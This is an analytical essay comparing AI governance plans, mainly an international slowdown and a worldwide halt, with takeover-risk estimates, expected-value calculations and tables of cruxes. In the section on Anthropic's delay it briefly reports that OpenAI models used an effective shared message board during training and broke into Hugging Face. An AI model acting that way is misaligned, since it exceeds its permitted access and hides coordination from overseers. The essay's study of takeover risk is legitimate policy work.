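Greenblatt compared five plans and put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. But Plan A requires governments to cooperate for ten years, and safety researchers can't make that happen by choosing it. He concluded that people should mainly work on Plans C and D.

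The reasoning is like that of an organisation deciding what to campaign for. Suppose a research group could reduce the risk of takeover by a tenth, whichever plan the world ends up with. Under Plan A this would lower the risk from 7% to 6.3%, a gain of 0.7 percentage points. If the risk under Plan D were 40%, the gain would be 4 points. Suppose also that the chance of ending up with Plan D is 40% and the chance of Plan A is 5%. (Apart from the 7%, these figures are only illustrations.) The expected gains are then

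- for Plan D, 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points
- for Plan A, 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 points.

The group's work would do about 46 times as much good in expectation under Plan D as under Plan A, although Plan A is much safer. Plan E is the most dangerous, but safety research would help little there because hardly anybody would use the research. Greenblatt thinks the useful work in that case is increasing political will.

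Someone who is good at persuading politicians could accept all of this and still work towards Plan A. On his figures, moving the world from Plan E to Plan A would cut the risk by 68 percentage points, so raising the chance of that move by one percentage point would cut the expected risk by 0.68 points.

The gap between 7% and 75% may not all be due to the plans. The figures are conditional forecasts, so they also reflect differences between the worlds in which each plan would happen. Greenblatt's figures cover only the risk of AI takeover. His Plan B might look worse if the figures included the risk that China would go to war to stop the US from getting so far ahead.

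### Slow down or stop?

Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, which compares a verified slowdown (Plan A), a worldwide halt (Plan S) and three versions of a race. Eli Lifland, another co-author, thinks Plan S would be much better than any of the races but worse than Plan A, mainly because an international deal might not last. He puts the chance that it collapses or is badly weakened within five years at roughly 35–40%, with the two outcomes about equally likely, and stresses how uncertain this estimate is. If a deal is going to fail, he wants the time before then to have been used well. Three years of Plan A would have given researchers better AI to help with alignment, while three years of Plan S would have given them time but much less useful work from AI.

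Lifland also guesses that a halt would be more likely to fail than a slowdown, because better AI could help governments keep a deal going. *plan a by ai 2040*, a review of the plan, raises the same hope. A rising power normally can't make credible promises about how it will behave once it is stronger, but AI systems that enforced the agreement might make this possible. Lifland isn't confident in his guess, since AI progress could also destabilise the deal.

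Nate Soares of MIRI instead ranks Plan S above Plan A, although he called *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he had ever seen. In a comment that Mowshowitz collected, he predicts that people who use AI to work on alignment will probably arrive at wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and he doubts that people in the middle of Plan A would listen. The best thing he expects from Plan A is evidence that frightens world leaders into switching to Plan S.

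Other supporters of Plan S emphasise its simplicity. Governments would have to enforce one rule, that nobody trains new AI until nearly everyone agrees it is safe. Under Plan A, regulators would have to keep making fine judgements for several years about which systems from dozens of companies are safe enough. Nobody knows how to write rules that reliably separate a good safety argument from a bad one. Supporters also point to human cloning, which governments have restricted for decades. That comparison is encouraging but not very close, because no country expected to gain a decisive military advantage from cloning people.

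Greenblatt thinks Plan A, perhaps unlike a halt, would still do some good if governments carried it out only partly or rather badly, because verification and transparency are useful by themselves.

Raymond Arnold has drawn attention to the question of how long such a deal would hold. A rough calculation shows why it matters. Suppose that Plan A needs the deal to last 10 years, Plan S needs it to last 30, and any earlier failure leads to catastrophe. If the chance of failure is d each year, the deal lasts n years with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. Suppose also that the alignment work done under Plan S has a 95% chance of being right, and call the equivalent chance under Plan A a. Plan S is then better when

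0.95 × (1 − d)³⁰ > a × (1 − d)¹⁰, or a < 0.95 × (1 − d)²⁰.

| Chance that the deal fails each year | It lasts 10 years | It lasts 30 years | Plan S is better if a is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 78% |
| 4% | 66% | 29% | 42% |
| 9% | 39% | 6% | 14% |

Lifland's estimate implies that deals fail at a rate of about 9% a year. Someone who accepts it should prefer Plan A unless they are extremely pessimistic about the alignment work done under that plan. If only a complete collapse counts as failure, the rate falls to about 4% a year, and anyone who gives Plan A's alignment work less than a 42% chance of being right should prefer Plan S. Soares might well be in that group, so he and Lifland could agree about how long deals last and still rank the plans differently.

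A plan's failure would not necessarily be a catastrophe. Lifland expects that a failed Plan A would leave the world better prepared than a failed Plan S. Tom Davidson's "dry tinder" objection is that a failed Plan A could also leave the world with far more chips for the race that followed.

The two sides don't always mean the same thing by Plan S. The version Lifland finds most attractive is a halt of at least three to five years, followed by much slower progress than in Plan A. Even if deals were very stable, he would want to build superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects would remain dangers in the meantime. Some supporters of Plan S want to wait more than 25 years before going any further. A short halt followed by cautious progress may have more in common with Plan A than with a halt of several decades.

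A longer halt is worth more if people have a good use for the time. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader suggested making people more intelligent, so that wiser generations could decide what to do about AI. One of the plan's authors replied that this would be almost impossible for most of the population in less than 30 years, and that a few enhanced geniuses might race to superintelligence faster. At a 9% annual risk of failure, a deal would have a 6% chance of lasting 30 years.

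The authors are not very confident in their ranking. In the same discussion, one of them wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". A person who had worked on the project for many months proposed a "Plan A*" that restricts the supply of chips and lets algorithms improve, and thought this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. Someone replied that it was one of about five plans that compete with the published version.

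Readers also disagreed about whether controlling chips and data centres is enough. One feared that researchers would publish an algorithm so efficient that anyone could run a superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict the spread of research. A second replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms helps only with a lot of compute. The author answered that restricting what researchers may tell each other would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. If the first reader is right, Plan A has a serious problem, but so does any version of Plan S that lets research continue.

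People who think a good outcome depends on which country leads have another reason to doubt Plan A, because it would let China nearly catch up with the US in compute and algorithms. Davidson, writing for Forethought, warns that if the deal then broke down, China would be much better placed to win the race, which could end with one dictator ruling the world. Davidson still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases this one.

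### What can one company's delay achieve?

While researchers compared treaties, Anthropic began to slow itself down slightly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the employees' open letter about slowing AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the company's explanation that its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for ways to slow down. The debate became more urgent when people learned that OpenAI's models had access to what was effectively a shared message board during months of training. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI noticed this only after its models had broken into Hugging Face.

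On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced three measures:

- Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

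In December the AI Futures Project published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, in which its forecasters modelled Anthropic's training delay. Their median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. A small effect makes sense because Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments and its competitors haven't stopped.

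This weakens the case that one company's restraint could replace a treaty. But the estimate leaves out some of what Anthropic gains. It covers only the first of the three measures, and six extra weeks of work on security and alignment could make the next model safer even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon. It also doesn't count any effect on politicians, who might find it easier to ask every company to wait once one has done so.

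The same six-week delay could achieve much more if a government imposed it on all its companies. The AI Futures Project thinks the US could already require its companies to slow down, with hardly any preparation. If they all waited together, American rivals could no longer cancel out most of the delay. Chinese companies still could, but Kokotajlo estimated in August that they were about six months behind.

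### Whose judgement, and which cruxes?

Many of these conclusions come from only one or two people. Hubinger's verdicts, Greenblatt's percentages, Lifland's estimate of how long a deal would last and Soares's ranking are each one person's judgement. Soares gave reasons for his ranking but no probabilities. Barnett and Scher, who produced their ratings together, say that they speak for their team and not for MIRI as a whole. Groups produced the 2024 heat map and the ranking in *AI 2040*, though its authors disagree about some of the risks.

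Some of these comparisons also share an author or an employer, so their conclusions aren't fully independent. Greenblatt helped write *AI 2040*, so its preference for a long international slowdown doesn't independently confirm his. Barnett, Scher and Soares all work at MIRI, and Hubinger worked there in 2020.

Their disagreements are more informative because they depend on questions that people could investigate. The table shows which plan each answer favours, all else being equal. "Plan A" and "Plan S" are defined as in *AI 2040*.

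| Crux | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could superintelligence arrive within a few decades? | Plan A or Plan S | Light touch or cooperative development |
| Is alignment very hard? | Plan S | Cooperative development, or a national project if AI arrives soon |
| Could an international deal last for decades? | Plan S | Plan A |
| Can researchers trust the help they get from expert-level AI on alignment? | Plan A | Plan S |
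| Can regulators tell a good safety argument from a bad one? | Plan A | Plan S |
| Would governments destroy data centres if a rival cheated? | Plan A | Plan A*, or Plan S with limits on chips |
| Could someone build superintelligence with few chips? | A halt that also restricts research | Plan A, or a halt that restricts only compute |
| Can defences keep up with AI-assisted weapons? | Cooperative development | Plan S or a national project |
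| Could the winner of a race control its superintelligence? | A national project, for people who mainly fear a Chinese victory | Plan A or Plan S |
| Will governments act before AI becomes dangerous? | Work on treaties and verification | Safety work inside companies, as in Greenblatt's Plans C and D |

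## What are the strongest objections to comparing whole plans?

Lifland and Soares disagree about whether a slowdown or a halt is better, but both think complete plans are worth comparing. Others reject such comparisons entirely, some for reasons much older than AI.

### Should governments take small steps instead?

The political scientist Charles Lindblom made the classic case against comprehensive planning in *The science of "muddling" through* (1959). He imagined an official in charge of policy on inflation. The official could rank every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings. He could then list every possible policy, from abolishing prices to abolishing all public controls, and work out which gave the best result. Alternatively, he could try to keep prices level, bear a few other goals in mind, compare a handful of familiar policies and expect to try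 again later.

Lindblom called these the "root" and "branch" methods and recommended the second. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through* lists the differences. Officials who use the branch method leave out important outcomes, values and alternatives. They need little theory because they make a series of small comparisons. They judge a policy by whether people can agree on it, even if for different reasons. The *AI 2027* team and its critics agreed in this way when both endorsed independent audits.

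Inflation is simple compared with superintelligence, and nobody has a tested theory of how a world with superintelligence would work. A government that required audits this year could see how they went, fix the problems and then decide what to do next.

Séb Krier of Google DeepMind made a similar case against *AI 2040*. He thinks a scenario fixes its assumptions at the start, which forces readers to argue within its framework. He also thinks writers can easily design a scenario to favour a particular outcome, and that the detail can make it seem more coherent than it is. In his view, the plan settles too much in advance, and he would rather proceed by trial and error except for a few risks such as biosecurity. He argues that people learn about a technology by developing it, and that they would be in a far worse position today if they had paused at GPT-2, an early language model.

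The AI Futures Project answered Krier in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Its members expect events to diverge from their plan, as events did from the plans for the Normandy landings, but they think nobody could have coordinated the landings without a plan. They say coherent scenarios are hard to write because ideas that seemed good often turned out to clash with another part of the story. They also argue that Plan A gives people ten more years of trial and error, with public results, and that the long pause comes only when AI is about as capable as developers can control.

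Their answer about coherence is only partly convincing. Checking for inconsistencies removes some bad ideas, but two scenarios with opposite conclusions can both be consistent, and a consistent story can still be very unlikely. Krier's complaint about fixed assumptions is a good reason not to rely on one scenario, but it has less force against a comparison of several scenarios by people who disagree.

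On trial and error, each side is right about a different stage. Plan A would leave much more time to learn about AI before anyone built superintelligence. But it begins with enormous commitments, such as publishing nearly all AI research, which would be hard to test on a small scale. A reader of the response made this point, calling mandatory transparency "a very big upfront change". One of the plan's authors told another reader that total transparency isn't essential to the plan and that laxer versions would also work. Starting with one of those would partly meet Krier's objection.

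Some small steps can't be undone. Pal's *Assessing incrementalism* (2011) examined five assumptions behind Lindblom's theory. Two, about the limits of human reasoning and the value of practical knowledge, held up well. But research on path dependency, in which early choices restrict later ones, had challenged the assumption that officials can reverse a small step that goes wrong. The intelligence explosion in the Plan D scenario takes only about a year, so a government that reviewed its AI policy annually might get only one chance to correct it.

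The value of a step can also depend on what follows it. Suppose the US and China consider declaring where all their AI chips are. On its own, this would make the world worse by 3 points, because each country would be telling the other where to aim its missiles. If inspections and limits followed, the whole package would make the world better by 10 points. If p is the chance that they follow, the declaration is worth

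10p − 3(1 − p),

which is positive when p is above 3/13, or about 23%. An official who looked only at the first step would reject it. To estimate p, the official would need to know what the rest of the plan was and who had agreed to it.

The same is true of winning a race. A country with a year's lead in AI could attack its rival's projects, sell the rival access to its own models, or just enjoy the economic growth until the rival caught up. We can't judge how much the lead is worth without knowing how the country would use it, so "win the race" is a less clear first step than it sounds.

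Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, has suggested thinking about a "playbook" instead of a plan. He says people need a plan when they will almost certainly fail by default and need several particular things to go right, as when starting a company. He thinks AI is different because there is a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover even without much more effort. His playbook has four kinds of measures: alignment research, standards and monitoring for dangerous AI, a successful but careful AI company, and better information security. He chose measures that each help somewhat if they partly succeed, even if people neglect the other three, so most people can work on whichever suits them best.

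This works well if the effects simply add up. If each measure cut the risk by 3 percentage points whatever happened to the others, nobody would need to coordinate them. But some measures do harm without a partner, as limits on training might without inspections, and others get in each other's way. A careful company has to stay near the frontier to have much influence, which could speed up a race that regulators are trying to slow down. Karnofsky calls helping AI companies the trickiest item on his list, with the greatest potential for harm. (He also discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic.)

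A playbook is probably the better guide for a researcher choosing what to work on next. The researcher can't control which plan governments adopt, and work on information security would be useful under nearly all of them. Governments negotiating a treaty need a whole plan, but they could borrow from Lindblom when they write it. The University of Utah page recommends keeping options open, measuring whether a policy is working, and setting points at which to review it.

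### What if the best plan isn't on the list?

A ranking can't reveal a missing option. If every plan on the list has at least a 30% risk of catastrophe, and nobody has thought of one with a 10% risk, even the top plan in a perfect ranking is at least three times as dangerous as necessary.

This is a serious worry for AI because so few people have written whole plans, and many of them know each other. Krier complains of a "monoculture" in AI safety. He finds it unimaginative to describe a superintelligence that cures cancer and then propose only top-down controls on it, when competing or overlapping institutions might reduce the need for a global regime. Plan A's reply is that it already spreads power widely, since many private companies would work on alignment while regulators banned only the most obviously dangerous research. That may be true, but a better arrangement could still exist.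 And because Krier dislikes big plans on principle, his own alternative isn't among the plans being compared.

The list can also change how people see the plans that are on it. Suppose someone is choosing between X and Y:

| | Risk of catastrophe | Benefits of AI arrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan X | 20% | 2040 |
| Plan Y | 10% | 2060 |
| Decoy | 12% | 2065 |

X is faster and Y is safer, so the choice is difficult. The decoy is worse than Y in both respects, and nobody should pick it. But adding it can make people more likely to choose Y, perhaps because Y now clearly beats something. Psychologists call this the decoy effect. The effect is inconsistent, so it may not matter much for careful readers, but it is easy to prevent. Organisers can remove dominated plans before they show anyone the list. (A ranking based on regret can still shift with the list.)

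People also tend to prefer the middle option. In *AI 2040*, Plan A lies between several kinds of race and a worldwide halt, and the team that recommends it wrote all five plans. Readers may find Plan A moderate partly because of the plans it is presented alongside. They could check this by comparing it with each of the others separately.

The best response to a possibly missing plan is to keep searching until the likely improvement no longer justifies the delay. Imagine that each newly written plan is equally likely to have any risk between 10% and 70%, that writing one takes a month, and that each month of delay adds 1 percentage point of risk. If the best plan so far has a risk of r%, the chance that the next one is better is (r − 10)/60, and the average improvement if it is better is (r − 10)/2 points. The expected gain from one more month is therefore

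(r − 10)² / 120.

When r is 40, the gain is 7.5 points, so the planners should keep looking. When r is 15, the gain is only 0.2 points, much less than the loss from the delay. They should stop once they have a plan with a risk below about 21%.

The real range of risks is unknown. Good plans also often build on earlier ones, as Plan A* did on Plan A, so a later plan might be better than a random draw. Governments could begin with measures that several plans share, such as tracking chips, while other people kept writing plans. If this cut the risk added by delay to a quarter of a percentage point a month, it would be worth searching until the best plan had a risk of about 15%.

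### Can the best plan still be unacceptable?

In 2023 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a talk about how a company might align very powerful AI if it had to do so soon. When he published the transcript, he said he regretted his tone. He thought there was something like a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover if AI companies followed a plan like this and deployed such AI within ten years. He had lost sight of how terrible that was. His estimate had once been much higher, and he often argued with people who were more pessimistic, so 10–20% had come to feel fairly low. He noticed the error mostly by talking to Ryan Greenblatt and to Beth Barnes, who was developing safety standards for AI companies.

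Anyone who spends a long time comparing dangerous plans could make the same mistake. A 15% risk of catastrophe looks good next to a 75% risk, but if the catastrophe killed everyone, a 15% risk would mean 1.2 billion expected deaths in a population of 8 billion.

One way to guard against this is to set an absolute bar and reject any plan with a risk above, say, 1%. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on what happens instead. Shlegeris called it totally unacceptable for companies to impose a risk of 10–20% on the world. He also thought that companies would probably do something even riskier, so it was worth persuading them to follow a plan at least as good as his. These views are compatible because the companies could decline to build the AI, but a safety researcher can't make that decision for them.

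A single company may not be able to remove the risk by refusing either. Suppose a company thinks that its own superintelligence would carry a 15% risk and that a careless rival's would carry 25%. If the company drops out, the chance that the rival goes ahead is r, and otherwise nobody builds one. Dropping out is safer when

0.25r < 0.15,

or when r is below 60%. A company that is confident its rival will go ahead can therefore justify racing. If the rival has an equally low opinion of the company, it can justify racing in the same way, though both would think the world safer if neither did. A bar that governments enforced on every company would break this loop by making r very small. An absolute bar is therefore much more useful as a rule for everyone than as one company's private policy.

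Planners can also use a bar to decide when to search for a safer plan, instead of when to reject one. They could treat any plan with more than a 1% risk as an emergency measure. They could still adopt it if every alternative was worse, but they would have to keep looking for something safer and review the decision on a fixed date. These requirements have far smaller downsides than rejecting the plan, so the bar can be strict.

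Shlegeris similarly suggested that people worried about a takeover should perhaps aim for enough coordination to bring the risk down to about 1%, instead of settling for about 10%. This could involve spreading the automation of research over a decade rather than a year of explosive growth, or demanding much better arguments that an AI is safe. Plan A, which came out three years later, does both but still puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% or more, so by this standard it is an emergency measure too.

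Some people hold that it is wrong to impose a serious risk of death on others without their consent, whatever the alternatives. By this principle, companies that create such a risk act wrongly. But a government can't use the principle to decide what to do once the risk exists, because every option, including doing nothing, exposes people to a risk they never agreed to.

### Do people have to choose one plan?

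The physicist Max Tegmark divided the AI safety community into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race at all. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post from October 2025, argues that this division is counterproductive. Under Plan 1, people try to get an international agreement to stop the race and build superintelligence safely later. Under Plan 2, they try to make the transition go well even if the race continues. The post, written by someone who works on Plan 1, argues that the two plans aren't opposed, since a person who expects Plan 1 to fail can still want it to succeed.

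The author also thinks that Plan 2 gets far more money, so extra funding for Plan 1 might do more good even in the eyes of people who put more hope in Plan 2. This is possible if each plan gets less out of every additional dollar. Suppose that doubling the money for Plan 2 always reduces the risk by 4 points and doubling the money for Plan 1 always reduces it by 1 point. If Plan 2 has 95% of the money and Plan 1 has 5%, the benefit of a little extra funding is proportional to 4/95 for Plan 2 and 1/5 for Plan 1. An extra dollar would therefore do nearly five times as much good if it went to Plan 1, although Plan 2 is four times as promising. (These figures are invented, and the author gives none.)

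But dividing money is easier than combining policies. One commenter pointed out that people who have given up on stopping the race and are optimistic about alignment have a reason to go faster. Others want to build frightening demonstrations of AI first, then use them to persuade world leaders to slow down. That combines the two plans in sequence, but it could fail if the demonstrations came too late or used up the time they were supposed to gain.

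Whether two courses can be combined depends on who has to carry them out and what each leaves behind:

| Courses | Can people combine them? |
| --- | --- |
| Campaigning for a treaty and making a race safer | Yes, because different people can do them at the same time |
| Regulating US companies and making a deal with China | Yes, in that order |
| Plan A, then Plan S | Yes, because inspectors would already be in the data centres |
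| Plan S, then Plan A | Yes, but governments should limit chip production during the halt |
| Plan B, then Plan A | With difficulty, because sabotaging China would destroy trust |
| Racing and halting | No, because one country can't do both at once |

Plans A and S start so similarly that some people expect a shutdown to look like all of Plan A followed by two or three more steps. Their supporters could work together for years, but they disagree about the end. In the discussion of *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a commenter called a handover to AI in barely over a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and wanted to use the growing political momentum for Plan S instead. Somebody else replied that a deal against all AI progress couldn't last for millennia, so people would have to face the choice again.

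They don't have to settle this before sending in the inspectors. But waiting is risky for supporters of Plan S, because AI development will be harder to halt once the economy depends on AI improving. Before agreeing to help, they might reasonably ask for a vote on whether to continue.

Combining plans reduces the need to rank them, but governments still have to choose when two plans conflict. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* reasonably says that opponents of an international halt should compare it with the default outcome, not with an optimistic case in which the US spends its whole lead on safety. The post also says that a halt shouldn't lose merely because a bad version of it would be worse than nothing. But campaigning for a good halt could produce a bad one, so the comparison should account for how likely that is.

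### Who has the right to choose?

A small number of people have written and ranked these plans, while everyone would bear the risk. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, separates objections that the plan would fail to achieve its authors' goals from objections that it would destroy things the critic cares about. Planners can often address the first kind by improving the plan, but the second kind is about whose goals count.

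The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks Plan A's restrictions violate at least the spirit of the US constitution's protections for speech and privacy, and calls the plan a recipe for authoritarianism. Mowshowitz replies that Naam is comparing it with a world in which AI companies go at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong. This reply is good but incomplete, because two people could agree on what to compare the plan with and still disagree about how much freedom to give up for a given amount of safety.

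Krier worries that monitoring equipment in data centres would give governments new tools for repression. He thinks Plan A's inspections would catch countries that cheat but wouldn't prevent governments from abusing their power. The AI Futures Project answers that the US government can already see inside data centres if it wants to, and that Plan A would let the public and other countries see too. One reader objected that using such powers today uses up a lot of a government's political capital and that the government might lose in court. One of the plan's authors conceded that Plan A involves governments in AI more than they are now, which is a disadvantage for anyone who expects them to handle that role badly.

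Public participation could help decide how bad each outcome would be. Suppose Plan X has a 15% risk of an AI takeover and a 5% risk of a permanent dictatorship, while Plan Y has risks of 10% and 15%. X has 5 points more takeover risk but 10 points less dictatorship risk, so it is better if a dictatorship is more than half as bad as a takeover. AI researchers have no special authority to make that judgment. An elected parliament or a randomly chosen panel of citizens would have a much better claim to make it, but neither could find out by voting whether the risk of a takeover was really 15%.

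Participation can also improve the plans. According to Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, Lindblom later argued that policies are more rational, balanced and legitimate when many independent organisations help to make them than when a central authority does. Groups outside AI safety would notice problems that the planners missed. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, complains that Plan A has an American president rapidly reorganising an entire industry, even though Congress controls the money, private companies own the data centres, courts protect their property and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. A plan is more likely to survive adoption if it has already withstood objections from people in these institutions.

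The same goes for China, whose agreement Plan A requires. Mowshowitz would like to hear more Chinese perspectives on the plan. He reports one commentator's view that China might accept equality with the US in AI, but not a deal that made American superiority permanent. An American citizens' panel couldn't settle what China would accept, or consent on behalf of people there. People who haven't been born yet can't take part either, though they have the most to lose from extinction.

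The default race has the same gaps in consent. Nobody asked the public whether companies should try to build superintelligence, and if nobody ranked the plans, those companies would make the decision. The lack of a mandate is therefore a reason to involve more people in the comparison and to be wary of anyone who claims to have finished it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a way for people with opposite forecasts to approve the same plan. They would agree now on a set of triggers, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown or pause if enough of these occurred by a certain date. People sceptical of AI risk could accept because they don't expect the triggers to occur, and people worried about it could accept because they do. The side whose forecast proved right would then have a stronger claim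 to be heard.

Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why we should expect people to honour it when they have already crossed many supposed red lines. A law that took effect automatically would be harder to ignore than an informal promise. The triggers would also have to come early enough. Unemployment, for example, might not reach 25% until AI was already too powerful to stop.
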